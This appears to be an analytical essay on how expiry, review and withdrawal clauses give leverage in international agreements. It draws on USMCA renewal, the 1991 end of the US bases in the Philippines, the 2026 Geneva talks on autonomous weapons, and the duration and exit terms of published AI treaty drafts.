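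The protection has two large gaps. First, Trump could still withdraw with six months' notice, although lawyers disagree about whether a president can do so without Congress. He would at least have to act openly and perhaps defend the decision in court, whereas he could have ended a five-year agreement by doing nothing. The second gap, which matters more at present, is that the United States can stay in the agreement and impose tariffs anyway. In letters attached to the USMCA, it promised to exempt 2.6 million cars a year from each partner if it imposed national-security tariffs on cars. Trump imposed such tariffs in 2025 with only some exceptions for goods that met the agreement's rules, and whether this was lawful is disputed. The August 2026 tariffs on Canada have no general exemption for such goods.

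The United States turned to those tariffs less than three weeks after refusing to renew, which suggests that the refusal alone did not put enough pressure on Canada. While the agreement still has ten years to run, the clause gives the United States a reason to keep reopening the terms, but its power to force changes comes from the size of its market. That could change as 2036 approaches, because each refusal will leave Canada and Mexico less time to wait for a better offer.

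## The Philippine Senate's refusal to renew the American bases

In 1991 the Philippine Senate rejected a treaty that would have let the US Navy stay at Subic Bay for another ten years. Unlike in the North American case, the weaker party was the one that declined to renew. American forces had left by the end of 1992. This is one of the clearest examples of a weak state using an expiry date to make a superpower leave, but the date did much less to improve the terms on which the Americans stayed while they were there.

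### From 99 years to 25

The United States and the Philippines signed the bases agreement in March 1947, eight months after the Philippines became independent from American colonial rule. The agreement, *Military Bases* (1947), gave the United States 16 listed bases and other facilities "free of rent" for 99 years, with the right to use seven more if it needed them. The most important were Clark Air Base and the naval base at Subic Bay. The Philippines could not offer a base to any other country without American consent.

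Ferdinand Marcos, the Philippine president, obtained a shorter term for the base leases on a state visit to Washington in September 1966. He had no deadline to use as leverage, but Lyndon Johnson badly wanted Asian allies in Vietnam, and Marcos had just begun sending a force of 2,000 there despite strong opposition at home. Time's *Foreign Relations* reported that Johnson promised him everything he had come for, including farm aid, equipment for ten army battalions and a cut in the leases to 25 years, which moved the date for American withdrawal "from 2046 to 1991".

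The bases agreement had no fixed end date. The new article, in the Supreme Court of the Philippines' *Exchange of Notes Constituting an Agreement Amending Article XXIX of the Agreement* (1966), kept it in force for 25 years from 16 September 1966. After that, the Americans could stay until either government ended the agreement on one year's notice.

The Philippines reversed this default in its 1987 constitution, adopted after Marcos fell. Once the 25 years were over, the constitution allowed foreign bases only under a treaty that two thirds of the Senate had approved, so the Americans would have to leave if the Senate did nothing. Washington maintained that it would still have a year to withdraw after 16 September 1991. President Corazon Aquino thought Manila could give the year's notice in advance, and her government did so in May 1990.

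### What the Americans paid

The United States owed no rent for the bases and instead paid for them through aid, which Filipinos called rent. The table combines figures from Country Studies' *Political Economy of United States Military Bases*, a Library of Congress survey, with press reports of the talks.

| Talks | Demands and offers | Agreed payment per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Washington offered $1 billion over five years | None |
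| 1979 | Washington pledged $500 million over five years | $100 million |
| 1983 | Washington pledged $900 million over five years | $180 million |
| 1988 | Manila asked for $1.2 billion a year; Washington first offered $360 million | $481 million |
| May 1991 | Manila asked for $825 million a year for seven years; Washington offered $360 million a year for at least ten, plus $160 million in development aid | None |
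| July 1991, Subic only | Washington was ready to pay $250 million a year for seven years | $203 million for ten years, with $120 million extra in the first |

Waiting did not always help Manila. In late 1976 Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, doubled an earlier offer, hoping to reach a deal before the Ford administration left office. The Press (1976), a New Zealand newspaper, cited American sources as saying that the Philippines had refused because it expected more from Jimmy Carter. Carter offered half as much as Kissinger had, and promised only his "best effort" to get it from Congress.

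Marcos did win other changes in 1979. Under the United Nations' *Exchange of Notes Constituting an Agreement Further Amending the Above-Mentioned Agreement* (1980), the bases became Philippine bases with Philippine commanders, although the Americans kept control of their own facilities. The two governments also agreed to review the whole agreement, including its duration, every five years.

These reviews went better for Manila than anything in the record of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The yearly payment rose by 80 per cent in 1983 and by about 167 per cent in 1988, well ahead of inflation both times. The United States used the bases every day and had to keep paying for them, and the two sides could negotiate over a dollar amount.

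The 1988 deal is also the best evidence that the expiry date improved the terms. It covered the last two years before the renewal talks would have to end, when Washington had good reason to keep the Philippines friendly. But the review would have taken place anyway, and the Reagan administration also wanted to help Aquino, who had restored democracy and was fighting a communist insurgency. The date probably raised the price, though nobody can say by how much.

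### The renewal talks

Richard Armitage, the American negotiator, and Raul Manglapus, the Philippine foreign secretary, began the talks in May 1990 by arguing over $222.58 million that the Philippines said it was still owed. They settled the dispute partly by creative accounting, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). The American package included surplus hospital equipment and a loan programme shared with three other countries, and the Philippines counted $22.5 million in food aid that it had "overlooked".

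Manila and Washington then argued over time as well as money. In January 1991 Manila wanted all American forces out within five years of the expiry date, while Washington proposed to reduce them over 10 to 12 years. Manila later offered seven years at $825 million a year. By May the two sides were deadlocked, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Philippine Bases Talks Appear Deadlocked* (1991) reported. With four months left before the expiry date, the American offer of $360 million was lower than what Washington already paid. With development aid added, it was only slightly higher.

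The United States had made some concessions that did not cost money, agreeing to return four smaller facilities and remove all its combat aircraft, but it would not raise its financial offer. Some American officials wanted to suspend the talks until Filipinos elected a new president and Senate in May 1992, which was a reasonable plan if the United States had until September 1992 to leave. The disputed year of notice therefore weakened the deadline, because the Americans could hope to wait until the people they were negotiating with left office.

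In June Mount Pinatubo erupted and buried Clark in ash. Repairs would have cost more than $500 million, so the Americans gave up the base and negotiated only for Subic. The eruption also left the Philippine government in greater need of money, and in July it accepted $203 million a year. The Los Angeles Times' *The Philippines*, a post-mortem on the talks, reported that Armitage had come prepared to pay $250 million a year for seven years. He got ten years at a lower annual price. Armitage replied, "We did muscle them," when the ambassador asked whether the Filipinos thought he had muscled them.

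The end of the Cold War had made Subic less valuable to the United States. In the Los Angeles Times article *Philippines Vote Perils U.S. Bases* (1991), RAND Corporation analyst Donald Henry said the main reasons for having the bases had been the possibility of a Soviet invasion of Iran and of a general war with the Soviet Union. Neither now seemed likely. The Pentagon had spent several years planning for a withdrawal and could move much of Subic's ship repair to Guam, an American territory. After hardliners failed to seize power in Moscow in August, Washington took an even tougher line.

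### The vote and the departure

The two governments signed the treaty on 27 August 1991. It needed 16 votes in a Senate that then had 23 members, and American officials privately counted only 10 as certain. George H. W. Bush said the United States had made its best offer. Aquino led a march to the Senate to pressure its members, but a foreign diplomat thought it mainly showed how weak she was.

On 16 September the Senate rejected the treaty by 12 votes to 11. Its president, Jovito Salonga, broke a tie by casting the twelfth vote, but the treaty would have failed without his vote because eight votes were enough to block it.

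Opponents called the treaty "one-sided and unequal". Before the vote, one senator said that "the issue is respect, not money", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Time to Plan Orderly U.S. Pullout, Filipino Senator Says*. *The Historic Senate Vote of 16 September 1991* (Simbulan, 2018) attributes the result to a long campaign by the movement against nuclear weapons and foreign bases, which won over a traditionally conservative and pro-American chamber. Simbulan worked in the Senate at the time and regards the vote as a victory, so he may give the movement too much credit. However, the refusal to bargain over price supports his account.

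Aquino tried to undo the vote. Her government withdrew its notice of termination, accepted the American view that another year's notice was necessary, and proposed a referendum. American embassy officials and Aquino's aides told reporters that polls showed as many as 81 per cent of Filipinos supported the bases. No such polls existed, and one American later admitted, "I made the numbers up." Aquino dropped the referendum in early October and offered the Americans three years to leave.

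Both governments wanted this slower withdrawal but could not agree on its terms. The Philippine constitution banned nuclear weapons, and the US Navy would not say which of its ships carried them. Manila also wanted Filipino officers to gradually take command of the base, which the Americans refused. The talks failed in late December, and on 31 December Aquino's government gave the Navy a year to leave. The last American ship left Subic in November 1992.

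### Ending the arrangement and improving it

The Senate could end the arrangement because the Philippines owned the land. The audit office of the US Congress valued the American investment in the bases at about $2.2 billion (GAO 1992). The United States could remove equipment worth $1.4 billion, but under the 1947 agreement any buildings it left behind became Philippine property. No other country had to consent, and eight senators were enough to block renewal. In 1995, by contrast, the non-aligned states needed a majority of the treaty's parties and could not agree on what to ask for.

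The default if nobody acted was just as important. The United States still has a naval base at Guantánamo Bay, on land Cuba owns and against the Cuban government's wishes, under a 1934 treaty with no end date that lets the lease run until both sides agree to end it. In the Philippines, the agreement allowed either side to leave, and the constitution required the Americans to go unless senators voted for them to stay. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary, accepted this before the vote, saying, "We won't stay where we're not wanted."

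This power did not turn into better terms, because those who could credibly threaten to end the bases were not negotiating the price. Aquino's government wanted a deal. The bases had directly employed between 42,000 and 68,000 Filipinos in the late 1980s, and the Philippines was the third-largest recipient of American aid. Washington could see that the government would lose heavily from a lapse, so it held out for a cheap agreement. Many senators preferred a lapse, so their threat was real, but more money would not necessarily have changed their minds. Teodoro Locsin, an adviser to Aquino who opposed the treaty, would have let the Americans stay for five years without paying, because that would give Filipinos "the moral high ground".

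A government can sometimes use a hostile legislature as leverage by telling the other side that the legislature will reject anything less. Manila might have done this, but the Americans, as they later conceded, badly underestimated opposition to the treaty and overestimated Aquino's influence. By the time they worked out how the senators would vote, the treaty was complete and Subic was worth less to them. A payment of $250 million for seven years might have won over a few senators, but the treaty was five votes short. Even after the Senate showed that it would let the bases go, Washington did not offer more.

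The refusal hurt the Philippines economically. About 32,000 people worked at Subic alone, and the neighbouring city of Olongapo depended on the base. The country also lost the $203 million a year, but it recovered a deep-water port it could use commercially. On the twenty-sixth anniversary of the vote, the Liberal Party, to which Salonga had belonged, pointed out that the economy had not collapsed and that investors had stayed. The party had an obvious interest in saying so, but the predictions of disaster were wrong.

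### How American forces came back

In 1991 Henry listed Chinese expansion and a conflict in the South China Sea among the remaining dangers in Asia, and noted that the Pentagon did not take them very seriously. In early 1995, little more than two years after the US Navy left, the Philippines discovered that China had built structures on Mischief Reef, which both countries claim. American protection now seemed more valuable. In May 1999 the Philippine Senate voted 18 to five to approve the Visiting Forces Agreement, which sets the legal terms for American troops who come to train.

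A second agreement in 2014 let the United States rotate troops through Philippine bases and build facilities there. The Philippine government made it without a Senate vote, and the country's Supreme Court dismissed a challenge in January 2016, ruling that the agreement did not have to be a treaty. Kimura's *The Long and Winding Road* reports that the Americans asked to use eight sites, including the former bases at Subic and Clark. The two governments chose five locations at first and added four in 2023.

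The Philippines has used its right to leave once since then. In February 2020 President Rodrigo Duterte gave 180 days' notice that he was ending the Visiting Forces Agreement. He suspended the notice before it took effect and withdrew it in July 2021.

The terms of 2014 are in some ways much better for the Philippines than those of 1947 or 1991. The Americans are not allowed permanent bases, and the sites remain under Philippine control. The refusal of 1991 probably helped bring about these better terms by forcing any later government to start afresh under the constitution, although they took more than 20 years and a new threat from China. As in 1947, the Americans pay no rent. The agreement's first ten-year term ended in 2024, but the agreement continues until one side gives a year's notice, so the Americans no longer need a vote in Manila to stay.

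## The November 2026 conference on autonomous weapons

The Philippine Senate could end the American bases because they stood on Philippine land. Governments that want to restrict autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without direct human intervention, have no comparable power over the countries that build them, so in November 2026 they tried to use a review conference instead. The conference is the closest so far to a real test of a review deadline on AI. Because the military powers had no existing duties to keep, it tested whether they would negotiate new ones.

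### The convention and the experts' mandate

Governments adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 1980 as a framework, to which they add protocols on particular weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A protocol binds only the states that accept it. The convention now has 128 parties and five protocols. According to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, the parties added the most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty on autonomous weapons.

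The parties meet every year and hold a larger review conference every five years. They decide by consensus, as at the NPT reviews, so one government can block even the agenda.

In November 2023 the parties instructed a group of government experts to draw up "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group had to work by consensus and report to the Seventh Review Conference, preferably finishing by the end of 2025. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025), which the parties adopted a year before the conference, quotes this mandate and schedules the conference for 16 to 20 November 2026 in Geneva. The experts met for only ten days a year and needed nearly all the time available. According to a United Nations transcript, their chair told the conference's preparatory committee that they had adopted their report on 4 September 2026.

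If the parties agreed on nothing in November, the experts' mandate would run out. No weapon would become illegal and no government would lose a right, so the military powers could accept that outcome.

### How supporters used the date

The approaching deadline helped supporters of a treaty recruit others. When the experts met in March 2026, just over 40 states were willing to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft. By the end of the week there were more than 70, including a group of African states, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 parties to the convention among them, just over half the membership. Reaching Critical Will reported that the chair had asked delegations not to introduce new ideas because he wanted a text ready for November.

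In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year. On 22 October, a coalition of 50 states, including France and Germany, called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a blog summary of Guardian reporting. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028.

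Supporters also went to the United Nations General Assembly, where no state has a veto. On 29 October its disarmament committee called on the convention's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 to five, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against.

The vote showed how isolated the two governments were, but support for a treaty was weaker than the vote suggested. An "instrument" can be voluntary, and only about 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The resolution also sent the matter back to the convention, where Russia and the United States could block it. Belgium had warned that month that failure to adopt a mandate would weaken confidence in the convention, implying that states might take the matter elsewhere.

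### Landmines and cluster munitions

Governments had twice before gone outside the convention to negotiate. At its first review conference, which ended in 1996, the parties tightened the rules on landmines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. That October, Canada invited willing governments to return to Ottawa and sign a ban by the end of 1997. The United States joined the talks late and asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, then pulled out when the others refused. In December 1997, 122 governments signed the ban.

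In November 2006, states at another review conference failed to agree to negotiate a treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Norway announced its own talks, and 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008. Each ban took about 15 months from the first invitation or meeting. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch cited the same figure in 2026 when she dismissed an American proposal for five more years of discussion.

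The second case is direct evidence that another forum can change a military power's position. In June 2007, four months after Norway's first meeting, the United States dropped its opposition to negotiating on cluster munitions within the convention. It wanted a weaker agreement there that would ban only the older weapons. States that had already accepted the full ban helped defeat that proposal at the 2011 review conference because they feared it would make the newer weapons look legitimate.

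But the United States, Russia and China never joined either ban. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, and Russia's invasion has since led some members to withdraw. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the mine ban over the following winter. Negotiating elsewhere has produced treaties quickly and once brought the United States into the talks, but it did not make the leading military powers give up the weapons.

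### The week in Geneva

Before the conference opened, Russia held up two smaller meetings under the convention, on 12 and 13 November, by demanding limits on when observers could speak. Both ended without an agenda. According to Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026), Russia was targeting the European Union, an observer that had used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Even the United States objected to the Russian conditions. Russia then blocked the review conference's agenda on the first day, as Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The other delegations got round the veto by negotiating informally.

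A clear majority supported a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted one within a year. The proposal then shrank as the deadline approached. The table is based on Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

| Time | Text under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
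| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The parties adopted the last version before dawn on 21 November. Experts will have two years to develop an instrument on these weapons under international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. They must again work by consensus and will report back in 2028. The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding.

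### Where the main governments stood

Russia opposed negotiations of any kind, and its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept the word "negotiate". Diplomats accused Russia of filibustering but thought the Americans were looking for a text everyone could accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which also summarises the Guardian.

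The United States nevertheless opposed a binding treaty. It prefers to let each state set its own controls in line with existing law, and it began the week by proposing five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines. It said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week, but this did not change its position on a treaty.

China was among the states that expressed support for a new protocol, or willingness to accept one. It risked little by doing so while Russia and the United States were blocking the proposal. China has also defined the weapons it considers unacceptable very narrowly. Its 2022 working paper described systems that, among other things, nobody could switch off once they had started. A ban on those systems might still allow most of the weapons that armies want. China's support is still useful to the states seeking a treaty, but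 the extent of that support is untested.

The states that wanted a treaty were not fully united. France and Germany had both backed the October call for a strict mandate, but France proposed a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts. Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Britain, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. In the final hours Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they feared leaving empty-handed.

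### What the deadline produced

The new mandate is for an instrument itself, whereas the 2023 mandate was for elements of one. This is a small step after three years of work, and the parties have still not said whether the result will be a treaty. They also set a date in 2028, so supporters will not have to wait until the next review conference in 2031. One diplomat said that a protocol "remains a possibility, and with a short-term mandate". Izumi Nakamitsu of the United Nations called the decision a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others would see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

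The deadline did much more to organise supporters than to move opponents. It gave supporters a reason to finish a text and declare their positions, and many did so in a single week in March. In Geneva, however, it weakened their position, because Russia used up time on procedure and the governments that most wanted an agreement made the concessions as time ran out. Developing countries had the same problem in the Kyoto negotiations.

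The decision does not require any government to change a weapons programme. Russia, which did the most to weaken it, is not one of the AI-leading states. A consensus rule gives every party a veto, so a treaty on advanced AI with the same rule could fail even if the United States and China both supported it.

### Whether the threat to go elsewhere mattered

Russia and the United States argued over individual words until the early hours of Saturday, even though they could have let the others write a protocol and then refused to join it. So they probably expected a protocol to cause them trouble even if it did not bind them. For example, American allies that joined might refuse to host the banned weapons or take part in operations that used them.

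A treaty from another forum could cause the same trouble, and neither government could veto its text, so both had a reason to keep the talks inside the convention. The review conference could put no other pressure on them, because its failure would have ended only the experts' mandate. The claim that another forum mattered more than the review is therefore right in principle, but it is harder to tell whether the possibility of an outside treaty changed what the two governments did.

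The American position fits the claim best. The United States came down from five years to two and accepted work on an instrument, much as it had agreed to negotiate on cluster munitions in 2007. But it kept its veto over the result, so it conceded little, and wanting to avoid blame for a failed conference would explain the concession equally well. Russia conceded less. It also started the week by blocking the agenda, which a government that seriously feared losing the others to a rival forum would be unlikely to do.

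Russia had some reason not to worry that other states would start their own talks. States ready to do so would not have feared a failed conference, because failure would have justified those talks. Stop Killer Robots had urged states beforehand to reject any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol, but they accepted a mandate that did. Canada in 1996 and Norway in 2006 had responded to failure by inviting other governments to negotiate. In 2026 one of the plainest public calls for a "parallel process" came from Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, who was still trying to persuade Norway and other governments to prepare one.

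The possibility of another forum therefore probably helped persuade the United States to agree to a date, but there is little sign that it influenced Russia. A firm invitation from a group of governments, ready to issue if the conference failed, would have been a stronger threat, particularly if some of Washington's allies had signed it. The positions of France and Germany suggest that those allies would have been hard to recruit while Russia was at war in Europe.

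The new mandate also makes the threat to walk out harder to use before 2028, because governments would be abandoning talks they have just agreed to. Løvold argues that states serious about protecting people from these weapons will have to leave the convention anyway. They could instead draft a treaty among themselves while the experts work, and have it ready to sign if Russia or the United States blocks the result in 2028.

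## Duration, review and withdrawal in published AI treaty drafts

The November 2026 conference gave government experts two more years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons. Researchers have already drafted treaties that would limit advanced AI in general. Most of the final clauses in these drafts come from the NPT and other arms control agreements. The drafts differ more in who makes decisions, which matters to weaker parties at least as much as how long a treaty lasts.

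*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed a worldwide ban on training AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computing power, at a time when few such drafts existed. It took some principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, but provided for a review conference every year instead of every five years. A yearly conference would let weaker parties question the leading states more often. However, the lack of consequences has weakened the NPT's reviews more than the long gaps between them.

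Later drafts are more detailed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has 15 articles with a commentary on each. MIRI is an American group that expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. A similar text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Finke wrote about how an agreement of this kind should end. Governments have signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, unlike these three texts, but it protects human rights and does not limit what AI systems can do.

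| | Scher and colleagues | Book website draft | Finke | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Unlimited | Five years | Unlimited |
| Review | Conference every three years | Conference of all parties at least once a year | New body proposes conditions for relaxing the limits | Conference of the parties when needed |
| Extension | Not needed | Not needed | Two more years if the parties agree | Not needed |
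| Notice of withdrawal | 12 months, citing extraordinary events | 12 months, citing extraordinary events | Four months, citing extraordinary events | About three months, no reason required |
| Consequences of leaving | Loss of large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment; possible attack if the state pursues superintelligence | The same | Left open | Duties end |

### A council of two

The agreement by Scher and colleagues would stop every party, including the United States and China, from training AI systems with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about three times as many. The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods. Within 120 days, each party would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips into monitored buildings.

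These duties begin at once and fall hardest on the states with the most AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan gives up the American lead. The weaker parties would therefore not have to wait decades for the leaders to act, as non-nuclear states have under the NPT. They would face difficulty later if one leader cheated or both decided to loosen the rules.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes it as "initially and perhaps ultimately" consisting of the United States and China. The Council would act by consensus, and either country could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs inspections.

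If Brazil suspected a secret training run in the United States, it could ask the US government for an explanation, due within five days, and then request a short-notice inspection. But the Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States could block the inspection. It could presumably also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. China could not overrule the United States either, but it would have its own intelligence agencies and would receive everything the technical body collected. A Brazilian company would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector to train even a medium-sized model.

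The two Council members could also together amend the agreement for all parties. Other parties may recommend changes, which the Council must consider but need not adopt. This is nearly the reverse of Article 155 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, under which three quarters of the parties could have imposed new rules on the states that mined the seabed.

Every three years the Council would convene a review conference for all parties, with a stated purpose similar to that of the NPT's reviews. The conference would have no power to change anything. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues note that governments have never amended the NPT but have adapted it through consensus at its reviews. The 2000 and 2010 reviews reached consensus, but none has since. If an AI review failed, the limits would continue to bind the AI-leading states, but weaker parties would have no way to obtain anything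 further.

A state would have its best chance of gaining influence before it joined. The draft allows the Council to expand, and Scher and colleagues expect governments to negotiate over seats based on the advantages they bring. The Netherlands, for example, might ask for a seat because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines used to produce most AI chips. Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips are manufactured, would be in a weaker position. Scher and colleagues suggest that, because its status is disputed, it follow the agreement without being a party, as it already does with the NPT. It would have duties but no vote, and no right to withdraw unless it negotiated one.

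### What a state gives up when it leaves

Scher and colleagues want their agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest several tests for this, including years of success in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. But the agreement doesn't set a date when the parties must decide whether those tests have been met.

A state can withdraw with 12 months' notice on the ground of extraordinary events, which is also the NPT's ground for withdrawal. During that year, it must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must also hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tries to develop superintelligence, the remaining parties may impose sanctions, sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, attack them.

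These terms take away most of the leverage that a right to withdraw might provide. In the earlier numerical example, a state that valued an unchanged agreement at 30 could credibly threaten to leave if being outside was worth 50 to it. If the state had no chips and risked attack, being outside might be worth only 10.

The states with the least capability would find the article hardest to resist, although it is worded the same way for every party. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. A country with only a few slightly larger clusters would have to give them up under the supervision of the two Council members. If it refused, either member could threaten force at little risk to itself. A country with no such clusters could expect the remaining parties to stop it from buying any.

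If the United States gave notice, China could demand that it dismantle its data centres, but could hardly force it to without risking nuclear war. The draft also lets a departing Council member keep its veto during the notice period, so the United States could obstruct the technical body's decisions about the American withdrawal.

Scher and colleagues write that these conditions go beyond what they could readily find in earlier withdrawal clauses, and that creating effective barriers to exit is "challenging" in practice. Their example is North Korea, which continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. They also fear that one country's departure could lead others to leave and race to build superintelligence. They accept that it may not be practical to maintain the agreement for as long as it is needed.

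They list three stronger measures that governments could add:

- The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chip clusters.
- Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences.
- The parties could move important data centres to third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner withdrew.

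Scher and colleagues suggest these measures to discourage withdrawal, but the second and third could also help weaker parties hold the leaders to their duties. If the chips needed a government's approval, that government could withhold it from a leader that broke its promises. A country with American data centres on its soil would have some of the power the Philippines had over Subic Bay. If only Washington and Beijing held the switches, the other parties would gain no leverage from them.

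### The same exit with one vote for each party

Article XV of the book website's draft has almost the same wording on duration and withdrawal, but the treaty would be governed differently. All parties would meet at least once a year, with one vote each, to set policy and adopt the budget. They would also elect ten of the Council's 15 members. The other five seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, who would not have a veto as they do at the UN.

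A simple majority of this Council, or eight if all 15 members voted, could order a short-notice inspection. The elected members could therefore send inspectors to an American data centre even if all five permanent members objected. Brazil's request would have a real chance of success. The weaker parties could also reject a proposal to raise the limits on training, a decision the other draft leaves to the United States and China alone.

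This would give the weaker parties a way to enforce the leaders' duties without threatening to leave, if enough of them voted together, which the non-aligned states failed to do in 1995. But the leaders would have a reason to stay out of a treaty in which others could outvote them, as most industrial states stayed out of the Law of the Sea Convention until 1994. The two-member council avoids this problem by giving each leader a veto. The book's website presents its draft only as an illustration and says its writers are "not well-versed in international law".

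### Finke's five-year term

Finke assumes a limit on computing power like the one proposed by Scher and colleagues and asks when governments should relax it. The paper does not cover how weaker states could enforce the AI-leading states' duties. It assumes that the signatories are China and the members of NATO, so most developing countries would not be parties. It also assumes that no signatory can switch off another's chips, which makes reputational damage the main penalty for cheating.

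Finke surveyed the final clauses of earlier agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, missile defence, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None of these agreements defines conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their final clauses mostly deal with states that want to leave before then.

The survey contains two factual errors. It gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but Article X.1 requires three. It also places Japan's notice under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty at the end of a 24-year period, but Japan gave it in December 1934, less than 13 years after signing. Neither error affects Finke's recommendations, though the first makes the proposed four months' notice look shorter than the NPT's when it is a month longer.

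The naval treaty deserves more attention as a case of leverage because a weaker party used its right to leave. The treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States and Britain each. Japan wanted equality, failed to get it and gave notice, which ended the treaty for everyone two years later. Japan did not win better terms. It was free to build more ships, but this was valuable only because it had the shipyards. Few weaker parties to an AI treaty would have the equivalent of those shipyards. Finke cites the treaty's "relative success" as a reason to leave out a withdrawal clause if no outside state could catch up, which is odd because Japan's notice ended the treaty.

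Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing the limits by four criteria:

- Accuracy is how well a condition reflects whether governments have dealt with the risks, even when companies or others try to manipulate it.
- Verifiability is how clearly everyone can tell that the condition has been met.
- Preservation of sovereignty is how much freedom a state keeps to change course.
- Precedent is how well similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

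Finke puts accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The paper grades seven types of condition, including these four:

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Progress in preparing for AI's risks | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
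| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

A fixed time limit is an inaccurate way to decide when restrictions should end, because the date arrives whether or not AI has become safer. Developers who expected the restrictions to lapse could spend the last months preparing to expand, so governments might need stricter restrictions to compensate. An expiry date would also give companies and others a single renewal decision to lobby against.

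Finke nevertheless recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke's model is the ozone regime, in which governments agreed in 1985 to study the problem and in 1987 adopted binding restrictions in the Montreal Protocol. An AI agreement would impose the restrictions first and set the conditions for relaxing them later. The grades offer limited support for this plan, because Finke did not grade it on accuracy, the most important criterion.

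The four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement gets enough chips to match the leaders and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre had taken about four months, so Finke chose a notice period that would let signatories leave in time to stay ahead. About 28 per cent of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had notice periods of four months or less. The clause would mainly protect the leaders from newcomers, since a signatory with no prospect of building frontier AI would gain little from leaving quickly.

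The expiry date has a similar bias. Finke does not specify what happens if the parties agree on neither the conditions nor an extension, but the agreement would presumably end after five years. As with Kyoto's emission limits, a lapse would release the states that carried the main duty. A small NATO member might be able to block the extension, but it would then face unrestricted development by countries it could not match. The United States, which Finke puts about seven months ahead of China, would have less to fear. If it expected to keep that lead, it could demand concessions in return for extending the agreement by two years.

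Finke suggests that the agreement of some signatories could be enough to move to the next phase if unanimity seems unlikely. The chosen group would probably include the United States and China, and the smaller members could lose even their formal veto.

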